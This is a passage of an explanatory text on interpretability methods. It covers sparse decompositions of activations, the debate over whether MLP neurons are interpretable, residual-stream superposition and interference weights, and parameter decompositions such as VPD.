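Matching pursuit makes errors when overlapping features are active together without being nested. Suppose a text has the cat feature at 1 and the cheerful feature at 0.5, so its activation is (1.3, 0.4). Matching pursuit selects the cat vector first and gives it a value of 1.3, leaving (0, 0.4). It then gives the cheerful vector a value of 0.32. Both values are wrong because the first step assigned all the overlap to the cat feature.

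### Curved features

A curved feature, such as the circle of months, is difficult to represent with separate directions. If each month has its own vector and the 12 are equally spaced, the vectors for neighbouring months have a cosine of 0.87, which a penalty on overlap would discourage. A plane can hold at most four vectors with no positive cosine between them, pointing both ways along two perpendicular lines. Any point on the circle is a combination of two neighbouring vectors from this set, so the reconstruction is exact, but most months don't have a vector of their own.

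A decomposition into subspaces can keep the whole circle in one plane, but it still has to describe the shape inside the plane.

### When activations reveal the data rather than the network

A decomposition could meet all of these requirements and still describe only the texts. Suppose that x lists which words a text contains, and a random matrix R turns it into an activation:

h = Rx

The activation is the sum of the columns of R for the words that are present. If few words occur at once, a sparse autoencoder could recover these columns. Its units would be interpretable, since each stands for a word, and its vectors would be nearly orthogonal by chance. But R is untrained, so this result would not be evidence of anything a network has learned. Sparse autoencoders also find interpretable features in transformers with random weights. Structure in the data can also produce more specific geometry.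 For example, word counts alone reproduced the orthogonality between general and specific concepts.

Later layers also don't necessarily treat an activation as the sum of its parts. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending on the length it was scaled to. Hewitt also found two vectors that each steered towards one task but whose sum steered towards an unrelated one. Hewitt searched for these vectors deliberately, so they may be unlike anything the model normally computes. Even so, a list of directions does not by itself explain how a network uses them.

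### Neurons as the parts

The neurons, which are the hidden units of the MLP in each layer, are an obvious set of parts that belongs to the network. They form a space with one axis per neuron, and these axes are perpendicular by construction. Unlike the axes of the residual stream, they have a special status, because the network applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so rotating the hidden units would change what the network computes.

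Interpretability researchers largely turned away from neurons because many respond to unrelated inputs. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued as a working hypothesis that this was mostly a misreading. Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B treated each neuron's positive and negative values as separate cases. About 90% of cases had one main job, and another 7% had two related jobs. The exact figures depend on the cutoff for weak activations and on what counts as a single job.

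Cammarata attributes many apparently unrelated responses to how neurons develop in training. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata also improved the architecture of InceptionV1, an image classifier that supplied much of the early evidence for superposition, and retrained it without changing its size or training data. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to between 99% and 100%.

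Two more detailed studies followed in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few of its many MLPs, known as experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero, the loss rose by only 2.9%. They also wrote descriptions of neurons, which another model used to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage or in random text.

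Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron promotes the token "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, although the inputs have little in common. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers.

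*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), questions how far the sparsity result generalises. It measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep for each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the largest model needed about 20 times as many neurons as the smallest. Understanding a single prediction may therefore take more work in larger models, even if each neuron is easy to describe.

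### Whether this applies to the residual stream

The right angles between neurons disappear when the neurons write to the residual stream. As Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, each neuron adds a fixed vector to the stream, multiplied by its activation. The architecture doesn't make these output vectors perpendicular. In each layer of GPT-2 Small, 3,072 neurons share 768 dimensions, so by the Welch bound at least one pair of output vectors must have an absolute cosine of at least 0.031.

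Evidence that neurons are interpretable is thus compatible with superposition in the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this combination, arguing that the stream needs compression much more than the neurons do, that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the resulting errors would probably not be worthwhile.

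Overlap in the stream also makes the connections between parts harder to interpret, because it can link unrelated features. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* reports such connections in a one-layer transformer with a 256-dimensional stream. For example, the token "IN" had its largest direct connection to "utions", which never followed it in the training data.

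The study rewrote the model's 2.9 million weights as about 331 million connections between tokens, positions, learned features and outputs. Removing the 70% that affected the output least raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1. But the connections that helped the model's predictions still outnumbered the original weights. Even with a perfect list of features, researchers would therefore still have to separate the connections the network relies on from those created by overlap between features.

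### Decomposing the weights

If activations partly reflect the data, one alternative is to divide up the weights, which determine what the network computes. Goodfire favors this approach, arguing that reading a model's activations does not immediately explain the computations behind them. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) set three goals for such a decomposition. Its components should be faithful to the original weights, as few as possible should be needed for any one input, and each should be as simple as possible.

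Exactness and right angles are again too easy to achieve. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, writes any weight matrix as

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where the vectors vᵢ are perpendicular to one another, and so are the vectors uᵢ. If the positive numbers σᵢ all differ, the terms are unique. This works equally well for a random matrix, so a decomposition can be exact, orthogonal and repeatable without finding anything the network has learned.

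*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) presents adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which builds on the method of Braun and colleagues. Like that method, VPD expresses a matrix as a sum of components uvᵀ, plus a remainder. Each component reads an activation with its vector v and writes the result along u, so it specifies a probe vector and a representation vector separately. VPD allows more components than the matrix has rows or columns, and their vectors need not be orthogonal.

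VPD selects components by the effect of removing them. For each input, it estimates how important every component is, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then scales components down by varying amounts, but never below their estimated importance, and trains the decomposition so that the model's output stays the same. The output must stay the same whether a component with an importance of 0 is removed completely, partly or not at all, in any combination with others.

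Some of these combinations are chosen to do as much damage as possible. Suppose two components make large contributions that cancel each other on some input. Removing both changes nothing, so they might look unimportant, but removing only one changes the output. The adversarial choice catches this case, so the method doesn't treat both as irrelevant. An earlier version used random combinations, which can miss such cases.

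VPD's components also bear on the dispute about neurons. Linsefors points out that VPD found fewer active components in the MLPs than there are neurons. If there were superposition in the neurons, we would expect more.

VPD comes closest to matching what the weights read and write. But according to *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which proposes a competing method, VPD has only worked on a four-layer model, and its components in larger models are uninterpretable and poorly suited to editing.
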